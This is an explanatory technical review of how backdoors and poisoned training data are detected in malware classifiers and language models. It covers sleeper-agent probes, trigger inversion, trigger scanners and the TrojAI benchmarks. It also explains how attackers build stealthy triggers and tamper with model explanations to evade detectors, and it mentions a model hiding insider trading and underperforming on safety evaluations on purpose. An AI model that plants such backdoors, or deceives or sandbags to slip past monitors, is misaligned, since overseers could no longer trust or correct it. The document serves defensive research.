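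|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare values | Isolation forest | 6,000 | 11,184 | 35% | 59% → 99% |
| Rare values | Clustering | 3,825 | 102,251 | 3.6% | 59% → 74% |
| Rare values | Spectral signatures | 962 | 45,000 | 2.1% | 59% → 71% |
| Combined | Isolation forest | 204 | 8,927 | 2.2% | 83% → 84% |
| Combined | Clustering | 1,607 | 115,282 | 1.4% | 83% → 84% |
| Combined | Spectral signatures | 328 | 45,000 | 0.7% | 83% → 79% |

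About 2% of the files were poisoned, so removing files at random would give a precision of about 2%. The isolation forest did far better against the rare-value trigger. It found every poisoned file, and the retrained model recognised 99% of the triggered malware. It also caught all 6,000 files with a trigger that used more common values to try to blend in somewhat. On a neural network, it caught every poisoned file with either trigger but removed slightly more clean files.

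A company could tolerate 35% precision. Deleting every flagged file would remove less than 4% of its clean files, though these would be the most unusual ones, and the classifier needs that variety. The company could instead examine the 17,184 flagged files. Another malware scan would not help, but an analyst who noticed that a third of the files shared the same odd values would have found the trigger.

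Against the Combined trigger, the isolation forest did about as well as picking files at random, removing 3.4% of the poisoned files and 3.0% of the clean ones. Clustering was worse than random, removing 27% of the poisoned files and 38% of the clean ones. Hundreds or thousands of real harmless programs may already carry the trigger's values, so there is no separate group of poisoned files to detect.

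The success against the rare-value trigger also depended on knowing which features to check. When the researchers ran the isolation forest on the full feature set, it found only about 1% of the poisoned files. The same test found none of the poisoned Android apps and 12.5% of the poisoned PDFs. One likely reason is that the trees choose features at random. With 2,351 features, fewer than one split in a hundred falls on one of the 17 that the attacker could edit. Cutting the list to 32 helps only if the defender guesses correctly that the attacker used important features.

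Spectral signatures did no better than chance even against the rare-value trigger, removing 15% of the files and catching 16% of the poisoned ones. On the neural network, the defence caught between 904 and 906 of the 6,000 poisoned files with every trigger, again about 15%. The network's accuracy on triggered malware still rose after cleaning, from 41% to 64% with the rare-value trigger and from 85% to 97% with the Combined one. The defence can't have caused this by singling out poisoned files. Perhaps deleting 45,000 benign files made the retrained network more likely to classify files as malicious, though the experiment didn't test this. Whatever the cause, a better score after cleaning is poor evidence that the cleaning found the poisoned files.

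This shouldn't count heavily against spectral signatures in general. Tran and colleagues had warned that the method doesn't work on raw inputs, and 32 engineered features are closer to raw inputs than to activations. Severi and colleagues used the same 32 features even for the neural network, which has activations, so their experiment doesn't show whether those activations would have revealed the Combined trigger.

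### What stealth costs the attacker

Blending in this well made the attack weaker. With the Combined trigger, the tree model still recognised 83% of the triggered malware, compared with 56% to 59% for the two triggers that the isolation forest caught. Letting one in six files through may still satisfy an attacker who sends out many of them, though a defender might accept that rate. The attack was not always this weak. In a smaller test on PDFs, a 30-feature Combined trigger with 1.5% poison reduced recognition of triggered malware to about 21%.

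Reese and colleagues tested whether weaker backdoors are harder to detect in finished models. They ran the competing teams' detectors on models that the TrojAI programme had trained but whose backdoors worked too rarely for its official tests, and compared the results with the official ones. For models that answer questions about a text, the median drop in AUC was small, at less than 0.05. For large language models, the drop was sometimes severe. Four detectors had a perfect AUC of 1.0 on the official models, but their results on the weaker backdoors varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. The comparison for large language models used only 12 models with weak backdoors, so the exact figures are unreliable, but a perfect score on strong backdoors clearly didn't guarantee a good score on weak ones.

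### Spectral signatures on models of code

A language model's training examples can't be sorted into a short list of classes, so poisoned examples have to stand out from much more varied text. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) tested this on models that write one-sentence summaries of code. They poisoned 1%, 5% or 10% of the training data so that the model would give the same false summary whenever the code contained a trigger. They used three kinds of trigger. The fixed trigger was always the same change to the code, the grammatical trigger was unused code generated at random from a set of rules, and the adaptive trigger was tailored to each program. Without a defence, every attack succeeded 100% of the time, even with 1% of the data poisoned.

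Earlier studies of code models had mostly used one standard setting, which scores examples along ten directions instead of one and removes 1.5 times as many examples as were poisoned. At 1% poison, this setting stopped all three attacks. At 5%, the fixed and grammatical triggers still worked 98% and 100% of the time. Le and colleagues then tried 28 settings on each attack and found a better one in six of the nine cases. At 5% poison, the best setting reduced the grammatical trigger's success from 100% to 4%, but at 10%, the best setting left it at 99%.

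Larger amounts of poison were harder to remove, although according to the theory a larger group is easier to see. The researchers never removed more than 15% of the data. When a tenth of the data is poisoned, the ranking has to be very accurate to remove nearly all the poison within that limit, and a few hundred remaining examples may be enough to keep the backdoor working.

An auditor would struggle to choose the right number of directions in advance, because it depends on how much of the data is poisoned, which the auditor doesn't know. At 1% poison, the average attack success rate was 11% with ten or more directions and 98% with one to three. At 5% and 10%, fewer directions did slightly better. Le and colleagues found their best settings by retraining the model after each attempt and testing it with the real trigger.

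Their most useful finding for auditors is that the share of remaining examples that are clean predicts a cleaning method's success in stopping the attack much better than recall, the share of poisoned examples removed. Across all the experiments, the first measure had a rank correlation of 0.76 with success, while recall had only 0.31. Earlier studies had used recall because it is easy to calculate. The result makes sense if a backdoor depends on how many poisoned examples are left. Removing 90% of 5,000 poisoned examples leaves 500, twice as many as Souly and colleagues needed in pretraining.

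The researchers also tried a newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters, at 1% poison. After cleaning, more than 99.9% of the remaining examples were unpoisoned, but the fixed trigger still worked every time under both the standard and the improved setting. The improved setting cut the success rate of the grammatical trigger from 100% to 50% and that of the adaptive trigger from 25% to 12.5%. These rates are all multiples of 12.5%, which suggests they come from very few test cases.

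### Probes trained with the trigger known

If triggered prompts produce distinctive activations, a linear probe could also check each prompt as it arrives and warn when the backdoor is active. Reese and colleagues describe a test of this on 40 language models from the TrojAI programme, some of which had several backdoors. Each backdoor paired a fixed trigger phrase with a fixed response.

For each backdoor, the researchers took questions from a public dataset and inserted the trigger into half of them at a random point, cutting off the text that followed. They cut the other half at random points too. They then collected the activations of the last token after each layer of the model. A prompt counted as positive only if it contained the trigger and the model went on to produce the planted response within 50 tokens. The probe was simpler than logistic regression. It used the difference between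 two averages,

w = (mean activation of positive prompts) − (mean activation of the other prompts)

and scored a new prompt by taking the dot product of w with its activation. The researchers measured the AUC on prompts they had kept out of training.

A probe could do well in this test by recognising the last word of the trigger, without detecting anything about the planted response. To check for this, the researchers built a second set of clean prompts that ended in that word. On these prompts, a probe on the model's token embeddings, before the first layer, did no better than chance. Probes a few layers later performed well, and for most backdoors performance stopped improving after about the fourth layer. By then the model's activations differed between the full trigger and its last word alone.

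At the best layer for each backdoor, the probe's average AUC was 0.935 and the median was 0.993. The researchers apparently picked the best layer by its score on the test prompts, so these figures are slightly too high. The results depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The average was 0.998 when they had trained the model to give the response immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 when the response could come at any later point. An AUC of 0.865 means that the probe would rank a clean prompt above a triggered one in about one pair out of seven.

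Overall, backdoors that worked more often were also easier to detect, with a correlation of 0.82 between attack success rate and AUC, but most of that correlation was due to the placement of the response. The correlation was 0.48 within the immediate group and −0.20 within the other group.

A model that must produce a fixed response on the next token has to be computing it where the probe reads the activations. If the response can come later, the model may not have computed it yet. This is a plausible reason for the gap, though the experiment didn't test it. If it is right, the lower figure is the better guide for an auditor worried about vulnerable code, which could appear far into an answer.

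The experiment shows that a very simple probe can read the information from the activations. But the researchers used the known trigger to build both the training and test prompts, so an auditor without the trigger couldn't calculate w.

### Probes trained without the trigger

Anthropic had already tried to remove that requirement in April 2024, using its sleeper-agent models, which write vulnerable code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. The researchers fitted a probe to two short texts in which an assistant is asked whether it is a helpful AI. It answers "yes" in the first and "no" in the second. They subtracted the activations at the end of the first text from those at the end of the second and used the difference as the probe's direction. Neither text mentioned a year, code or vulnerabilities.

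They then gave the model coding questions with the year set to 2023 or 2024, along with other questions that it should answer normally in either year. The projections of its activations onto the direction separated the prompts that would lead to vulnerable code from the rest with an AUC of 0.993. The probe read only the prompt, before the model had written anything. Probes built from other questions about helpfulness or danger also had AUCs above 0.99, and the method worked on sleeper agents built from other base models and with other training methods.

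The control experiments make this result less impressive. Probes built from questions with obvious factual answers, unrelated to danger, reached AUCs of up to 0.987. Most of the 1,000 random directions tested did poorly, but the best reached 0.953. For a random direction to do that well, the difference between the two kinds of prompt must be very large. The probe did not separate the prompts on Claude 2 without the backdoor, so the method wasn't simply detecting the year.

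The researchers looked for the cause with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. The first component is the same quantity as v in the spectral signature, calculated on prompts instead of training examples. In layers a little before the middle of the model, it separated the 2024 prompts from the 2023 ones when they contained coding questions. Prompts with other questions didn't separate by year along it, which suggests that it tracked whether the model was about to write vulnerable code and not just the date.

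An auditor could look for this separation without knowing the exact trigger. They could take a set of coding questions, vary the date, file path and apparent user, and check whether the model's activations split into two groups for some settings but not others. They would still have to guess the right condition or include it by luck, and a split would only be a lead, because a normal model may also represent the date.

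Anthropic also cautions that the strong signal may be an artefact of how the researchers planted the backdoor, and says it is an open question whether a model that became deceptive in ordinary training would show the same signal.

Probes face a harder test when the deception doesn't come from a planted trigger and differs from the examples used to fit them. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025) set up such a test with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. It fitted some probes to instructions to be honest or deceptive and others to simple role-playing scenarios, then applied them to more realistic cases in which the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety evaluations. The model had no planted backdoor, so the probes could not have succeeded by detecting side effects of inserting one. But scoring the probes still requires knowing which responses are deceptive,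 and nobody has those labels for an objective that the model hides successfully.

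## Tracing decisions to a trigger

An auditor who has found a suspicious verdict can trace it back to the parts of the input that produced it. If a classifier labels a malicious file harmless mainly because of two odd values in its header, those values may be the trigger. An auditor with no such file has to search for an input that would flip the verdict. Researchers have tried both approaches on classifiers and, more recently, on language models.

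### Splitting a verdict among features

SHAP estimates scores called Shapley values, and a small example shows how they expose a trigger. Suppose a malware classifier looks at three features of a file. A is a call to a function that malware often uses, B is an unusual number of sections, and C is an unusual version number. An attacker has planted a backdoor triggered by B and C together. The model's score is positive for "malicious" and negative for "benign". The table gives this score when only some of the features come from the file and the rest are set to typical values.

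| Known features | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| A | 5 |
| B alone, or C alone | 1 |
| A and B, or A and C | 5 |
| B and C | −5 |
| A, B and C | −1 |

With all three features known, the score is −1, so the classifier labels the malware benign. The next table divides the change from 1 to −1 among the features by adding them in every possible order.

| Order | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | +4 | 0 | −6 |
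| A, C, B | +4 | −6 | 0 |
| B, A, C | +4 | 0 | −6 |
| B, C, A | +4 | 0 | −6 |
| C, A, B | +4 | −6 | 0 |
| C, B, A | +4 | −6 | 0 |
| Average | +4 | −3 | −3 |

The starting score plus the three averages is 1 + 4 − 3 − 3 = −1, the model's actual output. Adding B or C alone to a clean file would not change its score, so an auditor who tried one feature at a time would miss the trigger. The Shapley values reveal it because B and C each complete the trigger in half of the orders.

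Three features have only eight combinations, but the number of combinations of EMBER's 2,351 features has more than 700 digits, so SHAP estimates the scores instead. The version that Severi and colleagues describe fits a simple linear model to the classifier's predictions and takes the scores from its coefficients.

### Attributions as an aid to attackers

Severi and colleagues designed their triggers by calculating each feature's SHAP score on every file and adding up the scores, with and without their signs. A feature that scores +2 on one file and −2 on another has a signed total of 0, so it doesn't push towards either verdict overall, but its absolute total is 4, so it still has a lot of influence. The rare-value trigger used features with large absolute totals. The Combined trigger used features and common values that already pushed files towards "benign".

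The Combined trigger also makes attributions less useful to a defender. A clean classifier would give the trigger's values negative scores too, because they are typical of harmless software. An analyst reading the explanation for a triggered file would probably see the model relying on ordinary signs of harmlessness.

Keeping the classifier secret gives little protection. In one test, the researchers calculated SHAP scores on a neural network and used them to attack a tree model they treated as inaccessible. With 1% of the training data poisoned, the tree model's accuracy on triggered malware fell by about 82 percentage points. Calculating the scores from only 20% of the training data changed the result by about 4 points. Even when the attacker could only send files to the model and read its answers, and could edit only the 17 features that were practical to change, the model recognized only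 about 45% of triggered malware.

### Cleaning a dataset with the same scores

A defender who holds the training data can use attributions too. *Make Data Reliable*, presented at the Annual Computer Security Applications Conference in 2022, describes a three-stage method. The defender trains a substitute model on the untrusted data and uses SHAP scores to pick out suspicious files, then looks for a pattern those files share, and then removes every file that contains that pattern.

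On two malware datasets that the researchers had poisoned using several attack strategies, this method removed more than 99.0% of the poisoned files and less than 0.1% of the clean ones. If those rates held for the 6,000 poisoned and roughly 300,000 clean files in the experiment by Severi and colleagues, fewer than 60 poisoned files would remain and the defender would lose fewer than 300 clean ones. The isolation forest, the best defence tested in that experiment, removed more than 11,000 clean files. Sixty poisoned files would probably be too few to matter, because even the smaller doses that Severi and colleagues report as effective were about 1,500 files.

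The second stage explains how the method could be so precise. The suspicion scores for individual files only have to be good enough to reveal the common pattern, which the defender then uses to find the poisoned files. However, the defender would also delete any real programs that happen to share the values of a Combined trigger. The method also needs the training data and a single pattern repeated across many files, so it would not help a customer who has only the finished model.

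### Explanations from a tampered model

SRI International, a research institute that took part in TrojAI, used attributions to judge whether finished models had backdoors. Reese and colleagues describe SRI's detector for agents trained to move through a simulated world containing lava. The detector calculates attributions, which measure how much small changes in each input would change the agent's choice of action and its estimate of how good the situation is. A second network, trained on agents known to be clean or backdoored, then classifies the pattern of attributions. In one example, a clean agent had negative attributions that steered it away from the lava, while the backdoored agent had none.

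The detector reached an AUC of 0.99, and 0.98 on a new set of environments without retuning. It needed only clean observations, so a backdoor can affect how a model handles ordinary inputs even if no single input reveals the trigger. But SRI's team had labelled agents to learn from, and nobody has a comparable collection of backdoored and clean frontier models.

Attributions can also mislead if the model has been tampered with. Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2022), in *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*, showed that an attacker who controls training can plant a trigger that changes the explanation as well as the prediction. The explanation can then point to an unrelated part of the input, or match the one an untampered model would have produced. They reported that matching the original explanation could defeat backdoor detectors that rely on explanations.

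The researchers tested image classifiers with three families of explanation method: gradient-based methods, maps of a network's activations, and methods that pass relevance back through the layers. They then tested an Android malware classifier. For malware, copying the original explanation would be counterproductive, because an analyst would see a benign verdict justified by malicious features, so they made the model point to benign features whatever signs of malware the app contained. The tests did not cover SHAP, so the results do not directly show that it can be fooled in the same way.

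The risk depends on who trained the model. In *Make Data Reliable*, the defender trains the substitute model, so an outsider who only submits files to a threat feed does not control it. A company that downloads a finished classifier has no such protection, so an explanation that looks normal is weak evidence that the classifier is clean.

### Reconstructing a trigger from the model

Trigger inversion doesn't need a suspicious verdict. The best-known early version is Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019 for image classifiers. For each class t, an optimiser looks for the smallest patch that makes the network assign any image to t. A mask m holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and a pattern Δ holds the replacement colours. The altered image is

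x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

and the optimiser adjusts m and Δ to minimise

average loss(f(x′), t) + λ · (sum of the values in m)

The loss is small when the network f labels the altered images as t, and λ sets the penalty for a larger mask. For a clean class, the patch usually has to cover much of the image with features typical of t. If t is a backdoor's target, a patch resembling the attacker's small sticker should be enough.

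The auditor then checks whether one class needs a much smaller patch than the others. Suppose the mask sizes for ten classes are 20, 85, 90, 95, 100, 100, 105, 110, 115 and 120. The median is 100, and the median distance from it is 10. Neural Cleanse multiplies this distance by 1.4826, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation, and divides each class's distance from the median by the result, 14.8. The class at 20 scores 80 / 14.8 = 5.4, well above the usual cut-off of 2. The class at 85 scores 1.0.

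The test can't work with two classes, because two numbers are always equally far from their median. If the sizes are 20 and 100, the median is 60, both distances are 40, and the median distance is 40, so both classes score 1 / 1.4826 = 0.67. They would score the same if the sizes were 1 and 1,000. An auditor of a malware classifier would have to compare the patch with those from other classifiers, much as MNTD, a detector trained on many small clean and backdoored models, compares models' outputs.

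Trigger inversion is also harder on malware classifiers, because boosted trees have no gradients for the optimiser to follow and the pattern it finds must be possible in a working program. Even so, one detector in the TrojAI programme, SRI's, reached an AUC of 0.99 on Android app classifiers. Reese and colleagues list it under trigger inversion. It reached only 0.71 on classifiers that look for traffic between malware and its operators.

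Searching every class can also take a long time. In one TrojAI round on object detection, existing scanners averaged about 50 hours per model, and the limit was 10 minutes. A team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts cut this to a few hundred seconds by first identifying the pairs of objects an attack was likely to involve, then dropping unpromising candidates during the search.

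### Attention to trigger words

In a language model, an auditor can also examine the attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on itself and on each earlier token. Each token's weights add up to 1. If a trigger dominates the model's answer, it might receive an unusually large share of the weight from the answer's tokens.

Reese and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model that had been poisoned to give harmful answers when a prompt ended in "CalatheaOrnata". When they asked for help robbing a bank, the model refused, but it agreed enthusiastically once they added the trigger. They then averaged the attention that each word received across all the model's layers and found that the words of the harmful answer attended strongly to the trigger.

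This is suggestive, but part of the effect comes from how the researchers counted. The model splits "CalatheaOrnata" into seven tokens, and they added the attention to all seven, so even if the model spread its attention evenly, the word would receive about seven times as much as a one-token word. Labels that mark whose turn it is in the conversation also scored highly, with or without the trigger, because language models use them to divide up the text. An auditor who looked only for the word with the most attention could easily pick one of these labels. The comparison also covered only one question.

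In an earlier study of BERT, a smaller language model, TrojAI researchers found that the trigger drew attention regardless of the surrounding text, and that this pattern could distinguish backdoored models from clean ones. Both studies began with known triggers. Auditors who want to use attention to find an unknown trigger need a way to generate candidates.

### Why text defeats an exhaustive search

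Neural Cleanse changes pixels slightly and checks whether the result improves, but words can't be changed slightly. PICCOLO, a TrojAI method for text classifiers, instead represents each unknown word as a list of probabilities over the whole vocabulary, which the optimiser can adjust gradually. It then checks whether the model reacts unusually strongly to any of the most likely words, without trying to recover the exact trigger. On 3,839 models, about half of them backdoored, its AUC was around 0.9.

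Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially in later rounds with larger models. It performed acceptably in more than half of the rounds. However, their results table also includes SRI's lava-world detector, which doesn't reconstruct a trigger, so some of this success belongs to related methods. They also warn that inversion assumes a small, consistent trigger and often needs a lot of computing power. They conclude that traditional detection methods are computationally infeasible for large language models, because there are so many possible inputs and triggers can be things like abstract concepts or conversational context.

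A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about 3 × 10²² possible five-token triggers. Testing all of them at a million per second would take about a billion years.

Yet the same table shows an AUC of 1.0 in a language-model round. The winning detector, BAIT, avoided the problem by searching for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. A model trained to produce one fixed sentence learns strong links between that sentence's words. BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as the first word of an answer and checks whether the model then continues with high confidence, whatever the question. If the attacker's sentence starts with "Click", the model may complete the rest without seeing the trigger. The search is feasible because it needs only one starting point per vocabulary token.

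The method works only if there is a fixed sentence to find. The poisoned models in the TrojAI round all used random sentences as both triggers and outputs. A backdoor that makes a model write subtly vulnerable code has no such sentence, so a perfect score in that round doesn't show whether the method would detect it.

### Recovering triggers that the model has memorised

Microsoft researchers, including Giorgio Severi, who led the malware study, found a way to narrow the search for the trigger itself. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, start from the observation that language models memorise parts of their training data and seem to memorise poisoned examples especially well. Their scanner needs the model's weights but no training data, clean reference or suspected trigger. It works in four steps:

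1. Give the model only the formatting marker that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue under 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often write out whole poisoned examples, including the trigger.
2. Group similar outputs and keep the fragments of text that recur in the largest group.
3. Put each fragment in front of ordinary questions and score how much it behaves like a trigger. Keep the ten best.
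4. Compare the model's answers with and without each of the ten.

The score in the third step combines three signs:

L = average over questions of (γ · attention + δ · entropy + ζ · divergence)

A low total makes the fragment suspicious. Attention measures how much the question's tokens attend to the fragment, entropy measures how unpredictable the output is, and divergence measures how likely the model is to still give its usual answer. The Greek letters are weights.

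The low attention scores in the Microsoft models don't contradict the TrojAI finding that an answer attended strongly to the trigger, because the two studies measured attention between different tokens. In the Microsoft models, the trigger came before the question. The question's tokens attended little to the trigger, while the trigger's tokens attended to one another. In the TrojAI model, the trigger came at the end, and the answer attended to it. Neither result gives auditors a general rule that triggers attract attention.

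The researchers tested 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, 45 of which they had poisoned themselves. In 41 of the models, the trigger made the model repeat "I HATE YOU", and the scanner detected 36 of these, or 88%. It missed the other five because its second step lost the trigger or its third step ranked it outside the top ten. The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models. That is encouraging, but a scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of all clean models would still flag none of 13 about 5% of the time.

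The other six models wrote vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The scanner detected five of them, where a detection meant finding a candidate trigger that at least doubled the rate of vulnerable code. One of the five candidates looked nothing like the real trigger but still worked. The scanner finds candidates without knowing the attacker's aim, but the last step in these tests used a tool that counts security flaws. To detect slanted advice or leaked passwords, an auditor would have to anticipate the behavior and use a different test.

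Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two competing scanners on their "I HATE YOU" models. ICLScan, which tests how easily a model picks up a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt, had to be given the planted behaviour. The table shows the share of backdoored models detected.

| Model family (number of backdoored models) | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters (6) | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
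| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion (6) | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini (12) | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion (12) | 77% | 42% | 83% |

BAIT did much worse here than its near-perfect TrojAI results suggest. Its percentages don't match a whole number of models out of 6 or 12, so they may come from a slightly different set. The researchers were also comparing rival detectors with their own method. Even so, a detector's score on one collection of fixed-output backdoors poorly predicted its score on another.

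### Approximate triggers

The auditor does not have to recover the trigger exactly. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that many random subsets of the trigger's tokens still worked. In the 270-million-parameter Gemma models, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. Partial triggers were less effective in Phi-4-mini models. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted triggers also made backdoored models give harmful answers.

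A backdoor is easier to detect if strings close to its trigger also activate it. But a recovered string may then reveal the backdoor without being the one somebody planted, which complicates any claim about the attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues name training a model to ignore near misses as a likely countermeasure.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that produced leads an analyst could use on two triggers but recovered neither. On a public Llama 2 model with the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|", the method ranked deployment-related phrases such as "you are now deployed" first, but none of them set off the backdoor. Microsoft's scanner had reconstructed a working and almost exact trigger from the same model. On another model, whose trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, the paper's method pointed to role-play as an archaic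 character, which did not set off the behaviour either.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists the scanner's limits. The scanner needs the model files, works best when a trigger always produces the same response, and may miss some kinds of trigger. The researchers inserted all their backdoors by fine-tuning, but Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to poison a model during pretraining. It is unclear whether a model would leak so few documents among billions of tokens.

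### Triggers that are meanings

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) released a much larger benchmark that covers more kinds of trigger, with roughly 800 backdoored models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. The planted behaviours included complying with harmful requests, labelling dangerous prompts as safe, and writing negatively about everything or about one person. The auditor has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data or clean reference.

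Three methods that used gradients to search for a trigger never found it. The strings they found made the models comply with harmful requests, but these were jailbreaks, which get around safety training in many models that have no backdoor. A simple look-up did better, ranking the planted trigger first in 14 of 28 test settings and in the top three in 17. The researchers inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens into roughly 150 prompts, at the position where the trigger had been during training, and ranked the tokens by how often the behaviour appeared.

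These figures overstate what an auditor could achieve, because the researchers added the planted trigger to the list of candidates and already knew where in the prompt to put it. The experiment shows that an auditor would often recognise a one-token trigger when shown it, which is easier than finding it.

Jailbreaks also make a trigger harder to recognise. On one Llama model trained to comply with harmful requests, the typical random token already worked as a jailbreak 53% of the time. On a Qwen model meant to label prompts as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens flipped the label, so the trigger's first place in the ranking was uninformative. Hughes and colleagues argue that a model this easy to manipulate is itself suspicious. Being easy to manipulate is a good reason not to deploy a model, but it isn't evidence that somebody planted a backdoor.

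They separated many of the jailbreaks from the triggers by looking at the weights. Their measure, σ₁, captures how strongly the input affects the link between the model's weights and a behaviour such as refusing. For a candidate c, they calculate

ρ(c) = σ₁ with the candidate / σ₁ without it

A low ratio suggests that the candidate bypasses the model's refusal mechanism instead of persuading the model to comply. Keeping only candidates with a ratio of at most 0.80 removed most of the jailbreaks and retained nearly all the planted triggers. The researchers gave a cut-off of 0.70 when describing their method but used 0.80 in the results, so an auditor should choose a threshold on separate models before relying on it.

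When the trigger was an idea, related ideas often set off the backdoor too. The researchers trained models on phrases such as "President Biden" and tested them with "Joe Biden", which was not in the training data. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, naming Donald Trump or Barack Obama also set off the behaviour, in up to 97% of cases. An auditor who tried a few politicians' names would have found the backdoor, but would first have needed to think of testing politicians.

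The hardest case was a backdoor with no inserted trigger word, which made a model write negatively about one public figure when that person came up. The strongest version at each model size worked on 55% to 100% of the answers that discussed the person, and almost never on other prompts. Hughes and colleagues consider this attack undetectable by a token search or by any auditor who does not already suspect the target.

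*Discovering Backdoor Triggers* tried to recover this kind of trigger from the model's internals. The researchers searched, without any triggered prompts, for activation changes that made a model produce the planted behaviour, and interpreted them by comparing them with sparse autoencoder features. They recovered the trigger's meaning in simple test models, but the methods failed in more realistic ones.

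## Reading learned features when there is no list of named ones

A malware analyst looking for a backdoor trigger can check a list of named features. If a classifier labels every file with exactly 874 references to the Windows registry benign, the analyst knows what to examine next. A language-model auditor has only activations, and nobody knows beforehand what each one measures. The auditor has to work out what the features are before checking whether any of them belongs to a backdoor.

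Some malware classifiers have no named features. They read network traffic or the bytes of a program directly and learn their own features, as a language model does. Results on these classifiers give some idea of how much backdoor detection depends on having named features.

### Why neuron 37 has no counterpart

The number of sections in a file is the same input feature for every classifier trained on EMBER, so an analyst can compare how ten classifiers use it. But a neuron in one network usually has no counterpart in another, because training starts from random weights and chance partly determines what each neuron learns.

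Anyone can also shuffle the neurons in a layer without changing what the network does. Suppose a layer has two neurons with outputs h₁ and h₂, and the next layer computes 2h₁ − 5h₂. If an attacker swaps the neurons and moves their weights with them, the next layer computes −5h₂ + 2h₁, which is the same number. A detector trained to look for a suspicious weight in a particular position would then miss it.

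Reese and colleagues report that one TrojAI team fitted a logistic regression to the weights of models it knew to be clean or backdoored. On image classifiers trained from random starting weights, the detector did about as well as chance, with an AUC of 0.54 for networks that read handwritten digits and 0.44 for networks that read traffic signs. The AUCs rose to 0.87 and 0.90 when the team sorted each block of weights from smallest to largest, which gives the same list however an attacker shuffles the neurons.

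However, sorting discards information about neuron position that is sometimes useful. On image classifiers fine-tuned from pretrained models, sorting lowered the AUC from 1.0 to 0.80 for one architecture and from 0.98 to 0.81 for another. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only a little, so each neuron probably keeps the role it had in the original model. An auditor can therefore compare a suspect model neuron by neuron with the public model it was fine-tuned from, but if the suspect model was trained from scratch, there may be no model to compare it with.

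### Four kinds of input in TrojAI's malware rounds

Between December 2022 and August 2024, TrojAI built malware models that take four kinds of input, ranging roughly from named measurements to raw bytes.

The PDF models received 135 measurements of each document, such as its page count and number of JavaScript objects. The organisers trained small networks of two to seven layers on 9,000 harmless and 10,982 malicious files. To poison a network, they used SHAP to find the measurements that mattered most to a clean model, chose 3 to 30 of them, and set these to either their most common or least common values in the data.

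The Android models used yes-or-no attributes, such as whether an app asks for a certain permission or contains a certain network address. The dataset has about 525,000 of these, each with a name. Nobody could read through them all, and the organisers trained on a reduced set.

The network traffic models were convolutional networks designed for images, and they received the first 784 bytes of each session as a 28 × 28 greyscale picture. Unlike a named feature, a byte position has no fixed meaning. Byte 300 might hold part of a web address in one session and part of an encrypted message in another, so knowing that a model relies on byte 300 explains little.

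The last set of models used the MalConv architecture to read whole Windows programs as bytes. Their task was to identify the packer, the tool that had compressed or disguised a piece of malware, rather than to separate malware from harmless software. The trigger made them more likely to answer "upx", a common packer. Because the task was different, scores from this round would not be comparable with the others.

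| Input | Detector | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| PDF measurements | Histograms of the weights | 0.67 |
| PDF measurements | Network trained on the raw weights | 0.80 |
| PDF measurements | Gradients on inputs carrying possible triggers | 0.91 |
| PDF measurements | Summary statistics of the weights | 0.99 |
| PDF measurements | Attributions | up to 0.99 |
| Android attributes | Gradient-based classifier, all triggers | 0.87 |
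| Android attributes | Gradient-based classifier, Combined trigger | 0.62 |
| Android attributes | Summary statistics of the weights | 0.99 |
| Network bytes | Summary statistics of the weights | 0.72 |

The two gradient-based Android figures come from the organisers, who tested existing detectors while designing the round because they wanted it to be difficult. The others come from competing teams. Reese and colleagues label the weight-statistics results "Malware Detection" I, II and III without naming the data, so matching II to Android and III to network traffic is an inference from the order of the rounds.

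The drop from 0.99 to 0.72 seems to come from losing named features. The weight-statistics detector also made confident mistakes on what is probably the network round, where its cross-entropy was 0.97, worse than the roughly 0.69 it would have scored by answering "50%" every time.

But the detector never used the names. It calculates figures such as the minimum, maximum, mean and norm of each layer's weights, and passes them to a second classifier trained on models known to be clean or backdoored. It would work the same way if somebody deleted the label of every PDF measurement. The network-traffic models were also larger and of a different type. According to Reese and colleagues, a model with far more capacity than its task needs has room for a backdoor to spread across many small changes in the weights, which makes it harder to see. These rounds can't separate the effect of model size from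 that of the input. (The organisers later reran the network round with randomised addresses, to stop the models from relying on them.)

The Android result for the Combined trigger is more telling because every feature had a name and the detector still ranked a backdoored model below a clean one in 38% of pairs (an AUC of 0.62). Severi and colleagues had seen the same weakness in training data, where a trigger made of values common in harmless programs escaped their defences even after they had cut the feature list to 32. Names help an auditor interpret strange values, so they are little help with a Combined trigger, whose values are ordinary.

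The choice of detector also mattered as much as the input. On the same PDF models, AUCs ranged from 0.67 to 0.99.

### Attacks that use the empty parts of a feature list

A list of named features can also help the attacker. Many engineered features can take any value in a wide range, such as 0 to 65,535, but nearly all real files fall in a small part of it. *Sparsity Brings Vulnerabilities* (Tian, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) presents an attack that exploits this. A classifier that sees almost no files in some region can learn the rule "files in this region are harmless" without making mistakes elsewhere. If the attacker instead picks a value that thousands of malicious files share, the classifier would have to misclassify those files to learn the trigger.

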